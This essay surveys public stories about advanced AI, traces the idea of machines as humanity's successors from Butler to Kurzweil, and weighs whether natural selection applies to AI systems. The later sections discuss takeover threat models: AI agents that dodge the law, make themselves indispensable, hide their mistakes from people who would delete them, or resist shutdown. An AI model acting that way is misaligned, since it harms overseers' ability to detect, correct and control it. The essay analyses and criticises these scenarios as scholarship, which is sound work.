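# Successor, Burden or Benefactor: Public Stories about Advanced AI and Their Effect on Opinion and Policy

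## What are the main public stories about advanced AI?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence, existing or expected, that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Scientists, company heads, economists, novelists and politicians have told the public what such systems will mean, and much of what they say fits one of three stories. In the first, AI replaces humanity; in the second, people lose their jobs or savings because of it; and in the third, it helps people live longer and become more capable.

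In the evolutionary story, AI is a new kind of life, or at least a competitor, that may succeed humanity. Some people tell it as a warning and others as a hope. The English writer Samuel Butler told an early version in an 1863 letter to a newspaper.

The economic-burden story has two versions. In the first, employers replace people with machines, and the owners of the machines keep the gains. In the second, companies spend billions in borrowed money on chips and data centres that may never earn it back. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper written against predictions of imminent machine takeover, combines the two, describing lost jobs, concentrated power and an investment bubble in hardware that ages quickly.

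In the human-growth story, AI is a means to knowledge, health, prosperity or personal capacity. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a well-known essay telling this story in the autumn of 2024. Amodei imagines most diseases defeated and the human lifespan doubled. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays.

| | Evolutionary story | Economic-burden story | Human-growth story |
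|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A new kind of life, or a competitor | A replacement for workers, or an investment that may not pay | A tool that adds to human abilities |
| Who acts | AI systems, and the developers racing to build them | Employers, AI companies, lenders | Scientists, entrepreneurs, users |
| Who gains | The AI systems that take over | Owners of AI, at least for a time | Nearly everyone, the sick and the poor above all |
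| Who loses | Humanity, though hopeful tellers see no tragedy in that | Workers; investors and taxpayers if the boom fails | Anyone who has to wait for the benefits |
| What people should do | Stop or contain AI; in the hopeful telling, make way for it | Protect workers, share the gains, restrain the borrowing | Build AI and spread it quickly |

The rows follow a scheme from political science. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) breaks a policy story into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. The characters may be victims, villains or heroes, and the moral is often the policy the teller wants. An AI company is the hero of the human-growth story and the villain of the economic-burden story. In the evolutionary warning, it is something like a person who releases a power they can't control.

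### Stories, forecasts and imaginaries

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability so that anyone can check it later. An example is "There is a 30% chance that AI will do most bookkeeping by 2030." A story usually includes a forecast, but adds someone to thank or blame and a lesson about what to do. Two people can agree on the 30% and tell opposite stories about it. People may also keep telling a story after its predicted date is missed, because they can still believe its lesson.

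Barkett makes the point with a line from Altman's essay, "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Barkett reads this as a moral warrant and not a prediction at all, since it presents whoever builds that future as acting for humanity rather than for a firm. That goes a little far, because the line is also a claim about what is possible, and it could turn out false. But Barkett is right that a reader who took it only as a forecast would miss most of its force. Barkett also draws on the sociology of expectations, which holds that promises about a technology attract money and talent, and that these make the promised outcome more likely.

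Barkett calls a shared vision of this kind a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote her 2015 definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds in the same definition that these visions draw on shared ideas of a social order that advances in science and technology can bring about, and that supports such advances. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, trace the concept to 2009, when it first concerned national projects and ideas of nationhood. It now also covers companies and foundations.

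According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision counts as a sociotechnical imaginary only if others come to share it and people start working to make it real. Altman's essay alone is therefore a story, which becomes part of an imaginary once investors, engineers and ministries act on it.

The definition includes the word "desirable", so the concept fits the human-growth story better than the other two. Hardly anyone desires mass unemployment, and few desire extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev still apply the concept to stories of risk. This use is defensible, because a warning implies a future worth protecting, but "story" is the safer general word.

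### How framing works

People mostly encounter these stories in pieces, such as a headline or a paragraph in a news report, which communication scholars analyse as frames. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable or memorable in a way that promotes a particular reading. In Entman's account, frames serve to define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgement and suggest a remedy.

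Entman's example is American news during the Cold War. A reporter could present a distant civil war as a problem, trace it to communist rebels, condemn their atheistic aggression and recommend US support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these four functions, and a text doesn't have to perform all of them.

A writer's omissions can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described that option as 400 certain deaths, only 22% chose it. But Entman warns that a frame in a text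 may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it.

Here is an invented news paragraph, written in the economic-burden story:

> Halvard Mutual will cut 600 of its 4,000 jobs by June. The insurer borrowed $90 million for an AI system that now settles seven in ten routine claims, and staff will lose their livelihoods because of that choice. Customers wait two days for a settlement instead of nine, but that will hardly comfort a family without a wage. Firms that automate should have to fund retraining before they dismiss anyone.

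In terms of Entman's functions, the problem is the loss of 600 jobs, which the paragraph states first. The cause is the insurer's decision to borrow and automate, not pressure from rival firms or the wishes of customers. The phrases "pay for that choice" and "small comfort" express the moral judgement, and the last sentence gives the remedy. The paragraph mentions the shorter wait only as a concession. Entman distinguishes reports that include a few scattered contrary facts from reports that challenge the dominant frame, and this paragraph is of the first kind.

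The same facts in the evolutionary story, told as a warning:

> Halvard Mutual now processes seven in ten routine claims without human involvement. The insurer borrowed $90 million for an AI system that has helped cut the wait for a settlement from nine days to two. By June, 600 of the firm's 4,000 jobs will go. Every insurer that installs such a system leaves its rivals little choice but to follow, and people lose a little more control over the work that keeps society running. Governments should stop the spread while they still can.

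And in the human-growth story:

> Customers of Halvard Mutual now get their money two days after a claim instead of nine. The insurer borrowed $90 million for an AI system that settles seven in ten routine claims and frees people from the dullest work. By June the firm will cut 600 of its 4,000 jobs, and those who leave can turn to work that makes better use of them. Other insurers should adopt the technology quickly, and schools should teach people to use it.

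All three versions include every figure, but each presents a different problem (lost wages, lost control, slow service), with a different cause and remedy. Real examples differ more sharply than these because journalists also choose which facts to leave out. The human-growth version, for example, would read more smoothly without the debt.

### Fact and value

A writer could turn the evolutionary paragraph from a warning into a hope by leaving the facts about the insurer as they are and changing only the ending, to say that the system is worthier of the work and that governments should let it spread. The evolutionary story's factual claim is that AI systems will come to outdo people at nearly everything and take over what people now do and decide. Whether that would be a catastrophe is a separate question. AI successionists, who hold that AI should or may rightly take humanity's place, can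 share every expectation of the campaigners who want to halt AI development and still want the opposite.

People are also divided over AI's effect on work. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works, pairs hopes with parallel fears, and the same machine can inspire both. The hope of a life free of work ("ease") is paired with the fear of becoming redundant ("obsolescence"), and the hope of a much longer life with the fear of losing one's identity.

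In that survey, control determines whether a hope becomes a fear. Perceived control is also a core theme of the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of workshops in 2017 and 2018. This complicates the split between fact and value, because whether people will keep control of AI is a factual question. Much of what looks like a clash of values is disagreement about that question.

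In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) sorts American talk about AI by valence (is AI good or bad?), effectiveness (does it work?) and trajectory (how fast will it advance and spread?). The stories she calls Hype and Doom both present AI as powerful and advancing fast, but they differ on valence. Her definition of valence includes the effects that people anticipate, so it mixes predictions with judgements. Altman and Amodei are among her examples of Hype, but she also lists both among the signatories of a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They evidently agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Morris treats as a leading voice of Doom, that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree with him about how likely it is. Successionists disagree with all three about whether humanity's replacement would be bad.

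The economic-burden story claims both that AI destroys jobs and that investment in it is a bubble, and these claims are in tension. AI that destroys jobs because it does the work well should be worth a lot of money, so a bubble would suggest that perhaps it does not do the work well. Morris notes this tension in what she calls Denial, the view that AI is both harmful and ineffective. Both claims can be true if employers replace people with a system that does the job worse, or if the system works well but competition keeps its makers from recovering what they borrowed. Anyone who makes both claims together should give an explanation of this kind.

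### Other ways to divide the debate

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues distinguish four narratives about generative AI, which produces text and images. As Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises them, the existential-risk narrative is that AI systems could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Effective accelerationists want rapid development because they expect AI to solve global problems and consider the risks minimal. The narrative of immediate societal risks concerns current threats such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access. Advocates of balanced risks want governance that addresses both existential and immediate risks.

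The four narratives only partly match the three stories. Existential risk overlaps with the evolutionary warning, but a person can fear that AI with badly designed goals will cause extinction without thinking of AI as a form of life. Accelerationism is close to the human-growth story. Unequal access fits the economic burden story, but deepfakes don't. Balanced risks is more a position on policy than a story about what AI is. The four narratives also leave out people who welcome a successor and the worry about debt.

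Morris also objects that, under the fourfold scheme, the view that AI is a normal technology would count as "balanced" and therefore as the sensible one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, defend that view, arguing that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Morris calls it Normalcy and thinks it encourages complacency, given how fast AI has advanced in mathematics and cybersecurity. Whoever is right, the threefold division also leaves out this serious position, since a normal technology is neither a successor nor a saviour and need not be much of a burden.

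Some researchers describe debates instead of sorting people into camps. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 57 interviews with AI professionals with an analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three debates in which people take up and contest frames: whether developers make AI by explicit design or by scaling up computation until abilities emerge, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. This approach fits the evidence better than fixed camps do, because a person can combine positions, such as seeing AI as a mere tool and still wanting to slow it down. The three stories are also best read as accounts that people mix, sometimes within one speech.

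Two large omissions remain. One is the story of rivalry between states, in which the main characters are nations and the moral is to win, or at least not to depend on a rival. Oldenburg and Papyshev look for such assumptions in government policy and find that the United States treats AI as a race for leadership and Russia treats it as a strategic asset. A minister can tell this story without having a view on whether AI will replace humanity or enrich it.

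The other omission is harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos, and the one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, includes roles that none of the three stories has. In it, marginalised communities are both the people harmed and the people who should decide, and refusing to build a system counts as progress. Concern about present harms is mainstream. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media in six regions, found that existential threats peaked at 9.0% of coverage of AI risks, far behind societal and legal risks. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, a claim tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Present harms overlap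 slightly with the economic-burden story, since bias in a hiring system can keep someone from getting a job. But that complaint is about unfair treatment, and it would stand even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed and every loan were repaid.

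## Where did the idea of machines as humanity's successors come from?

The evolutionary story grew out of a comparison between boats and animals that was meant to explain animals. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. His theory of natural selection holds that a population changes when its members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. The Harvard botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain the theory in *Darwin on the Origin of Species* (1860), a review for the *Atlantic Monthly*. Fitting a new rudder to an old boat corresponds to variation. If boats could have young, they would pass the change on, as cattle do. Old boats would wear out or sink, people would choose the best sorts for each use, and one original boat would in time give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the types in between died out.

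Gray called this natural selection, though it is closer to cattle breeding, because people choose the boats. When steam arrived, shipbuilders found it wiser to design a new vessel than to put an engine in an old one, and Gray, who still allowed a role for God, likened this to the separate creation of a species. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes his passage as perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. The idea of machines reproducing had already appeared in the 1844 novel *Coningsby*, in which Benjamin Disraeli, the future British prime minister, marvelled at the sight of "machines making machines" in Manchester.

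### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler combined the two ideas while living on a sheep farm in New Zealand. He read Darwin soon after he arrived, and in 1862 he published a dialogue defending the theory, which Darwin liked enough to recommend to a magazine editor. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter was later reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

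Butler begins with how quickly machines had advanced, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He proposes that machines form a new kingdom of life, which follows the animals as the animals followed the plants, and he invites someone better qualified to sort it into genera and species. He traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that if everyone carried a watch, clocks might go extinct like the ancient reptiles. He also finds useless leftover organs in machines, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot that kept the heat off the table.

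Butler argues that human use shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He adds in a footnote that human selection works faster than natural selection but makes mistakes.

Butler asks what kind of creature will rule the earth after humans, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expects this power to do for machines what intellect did for humanity. He predicts that the machines will also be morally superior, since they will feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and that humans will be to them what horses and dogs are to humans now. He thinks people may well be better off that way, because farmers mostly treat their animals kindly and the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young.

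This kindness depends on the machines' need for people, which would end if machines could reproduce on their own. Butler thinks that day is remote but people are working towards it, since they would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He does not say what would happen to humanity afterwards. He ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. The Luddites, English textile workers, had smashed machines fifty years earlier to protect their livelihoods, but Butler's stated aim is to save the species. He says that if people can no longer live without machines, this proves their slavery has already begun.

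If human use decides which machines spread, the ones that spread should be those people find useful, and it is unclear why useful machines would end up as masters. Butler points out that more and more people spend their lives tending machines, but people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as a country depends on wheat. His last reply also makes his argument impossible to refute, because people who destroyed their machines would be taking his advice and people who refused would be confirming his diagnosis. He still needed to explain why people would go on improving machines at their own expense, and he offered a reason nine years later.

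### Limbs and parasites

But first he took the opposite view. Butler returned to England in 1864, and the next year he sent *The Press* an article called "Lucubratio Ebria", Latin for something like "a drunken night's work". He presented it as the product of a late glass of whisky, but admitted in a covering letter that he had written it on tea and that there was "hardly a sentence in it written without deliberation". His friend and biographer Henry Festing Jones later printed the letter alongside Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*.

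In the article Butler says that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as animals and predict their triumph. He now argues that machines are limbs. On this view they can't replace humanity, because they are part of it. In his account, a monkey picks up a stick, its descendants learn over millions of years to walk upright with the help of sticks, and they then discover that a stick works as a lever. From then on, humans develop mainly by adding parts outside their bodies. A man's memory "goes in his pocket-book", and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

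This is an early human-growth story, and Butler saw a difficulty that later tellers sometimes miss, which is that such limbs cost money. He concludes that the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms ever seen. He is at least partly joking, but anyone who counts a tool as part of its owner has to accept that unequal access to tools makes people themselves more unequal.

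Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains both views. Its narrator finds a remote country whose people have destroyed their machines or locked them in museums, persuaded by a prophetic work called the *Book of the Machines*. The prophet repeats the warning of 1863 and strengthens it in two ways, one of which is to answer the objection that no machine gives birth to another like itself. As Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of early writing on machines that reproduce and evolve, Butler points to flowers that need bees to pollinate them and ant colonies in which only some members breed, and argues that machines can likewise reproduce as a group, with different machines making different parts.

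Butler also explains why people would help machines advance. The machines, he writes, "have preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". In his account, people put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe they gain by it, and the machines live off them like parasites.

Machines could become parasites on people without any plan, simply because buyers want cheaper goods and manufacturers want buyers. The long-run result may be one that nobody chose. Butler does not show that this result must be bad, since people also pay for machines that leave them healthier and freer. But this is his best argument, and some modern arguments that natural selection will favour dangerous AI systems also start from commercial competition.

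The novel's other theorist defends machines as limbs but concedes that if they make the weak as capable as the strong, natural selection will no longer keep human bodies fit, and those bodies may waste away. Neill, in *The Machinate Literary Animal* (2014), finds both theorists inconsistent. For instance, the prophet believes that the future is already determined, yet inspires followers who destroy machines to change it. In her view, neither position "quite anchors the satire".

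### Did Butler mean it?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied in two letters to Darwin. In the first, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he first developed it for fun, then put it in the novel to show how easily a writer can make an absurd claim plausible through ingenuity and distortion. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the order of nature. In the second letter, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he assured Darwin that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". He repeated the denial publicly in the novel's *Preface to Second Edition*, where he hinted at a book guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy" without naming it.

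Critics keep reviving the charge that Butler meant to satirise evolution, despite the denials, Kerrigan notes in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development* (2011). Kerrigan thinks it very unlikely that he did, because he admired Darwin and sent him a copy of the novel. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, took most of the 1863 letter seriously and discounted only the call to destroy all machines, according to *darwin among the machines*, a web page about the letter.

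Butler wanted Darwin's good opinion, so his letters are not conclusive. But he had defended Darwin in print a decade earlier, when he had nothing to gain from it, and he later developed the idea of machines as limbs into a theory of heredity he sincerely held. Most likely, he believed tools extend people and used the takeover story to show what a skilful writer can do with an analogy.

Butler, whom people cite as a prophet of machine takeover, said he had offered the prophecy as an example of bad reasoning. The prophecy could still come true, but he was right that a resemblance between machines and animals proves little until someone shows that the same causes are at work in both.

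### Marshall and Eliot

Alfred Marshall came closer to showing this. In about 1867 Marshall, then a young Cambridge mathematician and later a founder of neoclassical economics, wrote a paper called "Ye Machine" about a device that could learn. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes how it works. Whenever two of the device's many wheels turn together, the machine links them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band until one wheel's movement sets off the other's. The machine thus learns to associate things that happen together. Marshall adds feedback, which encourages some actions and discourages others, and a second layer of wheels that lets the machine work through future events before it acts.

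Marshall then supposes that the machine could make others like itself. The copies would differ slightly by accident, and those that found fuel most easily would run longest. He concludes that natural selection "would thus be in full operation". In Gray's boats and Butler's letter, people do the selecting. Marshall's account leaves people out and still has every part of Darwin's theory: variation, inheritance and unequal survival. He was more hopeful than Butler's prophet, and thought that selection might give machines sympathy and a moral character.

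Hardly anyone heard this, because Marshall presented the paper to a small Cambridge discussion society and it remained unpublished until 1994. The surviving account of it contains nothing about jobs or wages. Marshall brought evolutionary thinking into his economics, and wrote in his *Principles of Economics* that "the Mecca of the economist lies in economic biology", but the fear of machine successors and the fear of unemployment were combined elsewhere.

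The novelist George Eliot imagined machines as humanity's successors in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). In the chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", the narrator argues with an optimistic friend, Trost, about where machinery is leading. The narrator expects machines to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. He thinks they will take the work of less skilled people first and then of the most highly skilled, until humans "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". By then, he predicts, reliance on machines will have left human bodies "pale, pulpy, and cretinous".

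In Eliot's story, humanity becomes useless, then feeble, then extinct, without a war. The economic-burden story and the evolutionary story were therefore already combined in 1879, with unemployment as an early stage of replacement. The step from uselessness to extinction is weak, because people without work can live well if someone shares with them what the machines produce. Eliot's narrator explains this step by bodily decline, whereas an economist would want to know who owns the machines.

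Eliot's successors also have no inner life, unlike the machines Butler imagined, whose minds were in "perpetual calm". Her narrator foresees a planet of "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with no consciousness to enjoy the silence. Present-day successionists still have to answer the objection that a world of brilliant but unfeeling machines may contain nothing of value.

Butler complained that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, but Eliot may not have needed to. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. Her narrator, when asked where such ideas come from, says they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

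### Robots, cyborgs and machines that design machines

In the twentieth century these ideas reached a much larger audience. The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". His robots are living creatures that a factory assembles from artificial tissue and sells as cheap labour. Robots do most of the factory's work, including building other robots, but they do not know the formula for the living material. After a scientist gives some of them humanlike feelings, they come to despise people and revolt. As Taylor and Dorin tell the plot, the besieged humans can bargain only with the document that records the formula. Čapek thus made the robots' future as a race depend on who controls the instructions for reproducing them.

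The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal made serious predictions about the far future in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He expects people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he writes, and mechanical man carries evolution forward. He also imagines hollow globes in space, ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. These colonies would build more globes and compete for sunlight and raw material, until the pressure drove one of them out of the solar system.

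For Bernal, then, the successor is a changed humanity, much as in "Lucubratio Ebria". He didn't want artificial life to evolve freely, except in experiments. He also took seriously the possibility that people would refuse the project and live more simply, or that the species would split, with one branch following each path.

American magazines added the other important idea, that machines could design their own successors. The British writer S. Fowler Wright used the idea in "Automata" (1929), published in *Weird Tales*. John W. Campbell, who became an influential science fiction editor, developed it further in "The Last Evolution" (1932). In his story, humans and machines live together happily until aliens invade. The machines design a more intelligent machine to fight back, which leads to still more intelligent ones, and the last of these defeats the invaders after humanity has died out.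 One of the last two humans takes comfort in the thought that "the children of men still live". The character says that machines leap ahead overnight instead of needing thousands of years for each advance.

Campbell thus had both the hopeful version of the story and the idea of runaway self-improvement before anyone had built an electronic computer. His 1935 story "The Machine" is gloomier. In it, a thinking machine set to improve itself comes to meet every need of its makers, who grow helpless and worship it. The machine decides that it is harming them and leaves the planet.

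Taylor and Dorin compared these and other works from the 1860s to the 1950s and found that takeover by intelligent machines was the most prominent theme. Several writers imagined friendlier arrangements, but with the possible exception of Marshall, each also described a worse outcome elsewhere. Most treated the evolution of ever more intelligent machines as inevitable. Only Čapek seriously explored whether humans might control how machines reproduce, while Butler and Bernal thought that stopping machine evolution would probably require giving up technological development altogether. The human body decays in *Erewhon*, Eliot and E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), but grows more capable in "Lucubratio Ebria" and Bernal.

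This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, so the later writers did not all reach their conclusions independently. Taylor and Dorin also looked specifically for machines that reproduce and evolve, which leaves out stories in which machines remain tools. And fiction writers have a commercial reason to portray machines succeeding humanity as inevitable, since stories in which people keep the machines in check would sell few magazines.

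Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and say they may have missed works in other languages. They also say there may be a bias towards gloomy futures, because young white men wrote most of what they reviewed. Čapek's play is the only work they discuss at length that wasn't written in English. Their findings therefore describe a mainly British and American tradition, and they can't show whether people elsewhere told the same story.

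### From intelligence explosion to singularity

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, turned Campbell's plot into an argument. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he defined such a machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

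Good's argument needs only one machine and its successors, not a population of machines, accidental variation or a struggle for fuel. The successor story then no longer depends on the analogy with animals that Butler had distrusted, but it does assume that each gain in intelligence makes the next at least about as easy. If the difficulty of further improvement grows faster than the machines' intelligence, progress slows and there is no explosion. Good's definition doesn't determine which of these happens.

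Good later reversed his view of the outcome, though his reasoning about self-improvement stayed the same. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the writer James Barrat quotes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

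In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which will inherit its culture but not its genes. He borrows the term "genetic takeover" from a theory about the origin of life, in which early organisms based on clay gave way to organisms based on DNA. He argues that human culture is now passing from bodies to machines in the same way, and that the takeover will be complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

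Moravec also compared computer vision programs with the human retina and scaled up to the whole brain. He estimated that about ten trillion calculations a second would match a person, and he expected a personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030. In his account, people who didn't want to be left behind could have their minds copied into machines. Much of his moral case depends on the family metaphor. Parents expect their children to outlive them and are usually glad of it, so a reader who accepts the word "children" has already partly accepted the replacement. The argument ought to establish whether a machine that shares no one's genes, and perhaps feels nothing, deserves the word.

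George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. Dyson looks for machine intelligence in the whole network of connected computers, where it might emerge without anyone designing it, much as Butler had described machines that reproduce only as a group. He places himself on the side of nature but suspects that nature "is on the side of the machines". Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), an admiring review, says that Dyson builds the book around the unresolved debate between Darwin and Butler and makes no attempt to "separate the fables from the facts". That makes a good story but is a drawback for readers who want to know whether the network is evolving.

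The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership, mainly through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that evolution speeds up because each stage creates the tools for the next, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He traces it from the first cells through human technology and predicts a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence will have grown enough to transform human life. He expects people to merge with the machines, so that humanity becomes its own successor, as in Bernal.

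Kurzweil supports the law with charts that show milestones such as the first cells, language and the computer arriving at ever shorter intervals. Such charts depend on the choice of milestones, and people remember more of them from recent times, which would make progress appear to speed up even if it did not. His case for growing computing power is much stronger, because it rests on decades of measured prices and speeds. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. Many researchers thought that was far too early, though it now looks cautious. But a good forecast about computers does not show that biological evolution and technology follow the same law.

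## Does natural selection apply to AI systems?

Biologists have a test that can show whether machines evolve, which Butler's comparison of machines with animals could not. In 1970, the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin divided Darwin's theory into three conditions: variation, differential reproduction and heredity. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, reproduces his list. By heredity, Lewontin meant that offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The conditions don't mention genes or cells, so the test can be applied to software as well as bacteria.

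Variation is easy to find in AI. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, and an agent is a model with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. Developers train many models, and users give their agents different instructions and goals. Heredity is also easy to find. A copied file is identical to the original, and a model retrained for a special purpose starts from its parent's weights. Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the designs and data that worked before.

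Organisms get much of their variation from errors in copying DNA, but software is copied with very few errors, so usually someone has to change an AI system before there is anything to select. Developers also borrow from rival companies, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection explains less as such borrowing increases. But Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this borrowing to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, and such exchange makes bacteria evolve faster.

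Reproduction is the hardest condition to apply, because it is unclear what an AI system's offspring are. They could be the copies running at any moment, the versions that users adapt, or the next model from the same company. Hendrycks doesn't think the choice matters, so long as each version resembles the one before. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) is stricter. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he describes today's large language models as cases of "persistence without descent", because companies keep retraining and updating them instead of letting them reproduce. That description fits a company's main product better than an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and pass on, because a thousand altered copies of one download look like a population.

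### Who controls the copying?

Suppose that people are using two variants of an AI agent. Variant A makes up 1% of the copies and multiplies by 1.10 in each cycle, whether a cycle is a day or a year. Variant B makes up the other 99% and multiplies by 1.05. In each cycle, then, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. It starts at 1 to 99 and must grow 99-fold before the two are equal. The number of cycles this takes is

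ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8

So A makes up half of all copies after about 99 cycles. The calculation is the same whether A spreads because it is more accurate or because it is better at hiding its mistakes.

Now suppose people find and delete 10% of A's copies in each cycle. A's factor falls to 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, so its numbers shrink, and after 99 cycles it makes up about 0.003% of the total. Lewontin's conditions all still hold, but the people who control the copying have reversed the result.

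They can do this only if they can tell A from B. If they can't, and delete 10% of everything, A's factor is still 0.99 but B's drops to 0.945. The ratio of A to B then grows as before, and A again reaches half after about 99 cycles.

### Competition between firms and armies

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, doubts that anyone will hold back the most effective AI, because companies and armed forces have to adopt it or lose to rivals that do. One company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Human checks cost money, so companies drop them after months without an error. People are also slower to switch off an agent that a firm relies on every day, so agents that make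 themselves indispensable last longer.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread a system's own information at the expense of others. A system can have them without selfish intentions, just as a cuckoo has none when it lays its egg in another bird's nest. Selfish people still cooperate because they need one another, but he expects AI systems to outgrow their need for humans. They could also go through many generations before people had time to react. He thinks people can prevent this by designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

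His historical evidence starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves, and nobody fully understands them. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, which he needs to show.

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the selection is artificial. Hendrycks answers in an appendix that a manager who must pick the most competitive system has little choice, and that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Even if so, his definition of selfishness is so broad that the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless. By that definition the power loom was selfish, and the argument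 shows only that firms buy machines that save them money. People would lose control only to systems that deceive them or resist being switched off. Whether those systems would outcompete others depends on how customers, courts and regulators treat the companies that use them.

### Dogs, airliners and poisonous potatoes

In a 2025 reply, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to cover a farmer breeding cattle. Hendrycks shows that AI meets them, but then predicts the selfishness that comes from blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing.

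To separate the two, Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully its members copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal cases because they reproduce without varying. For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how much intelligent agents direct the process.

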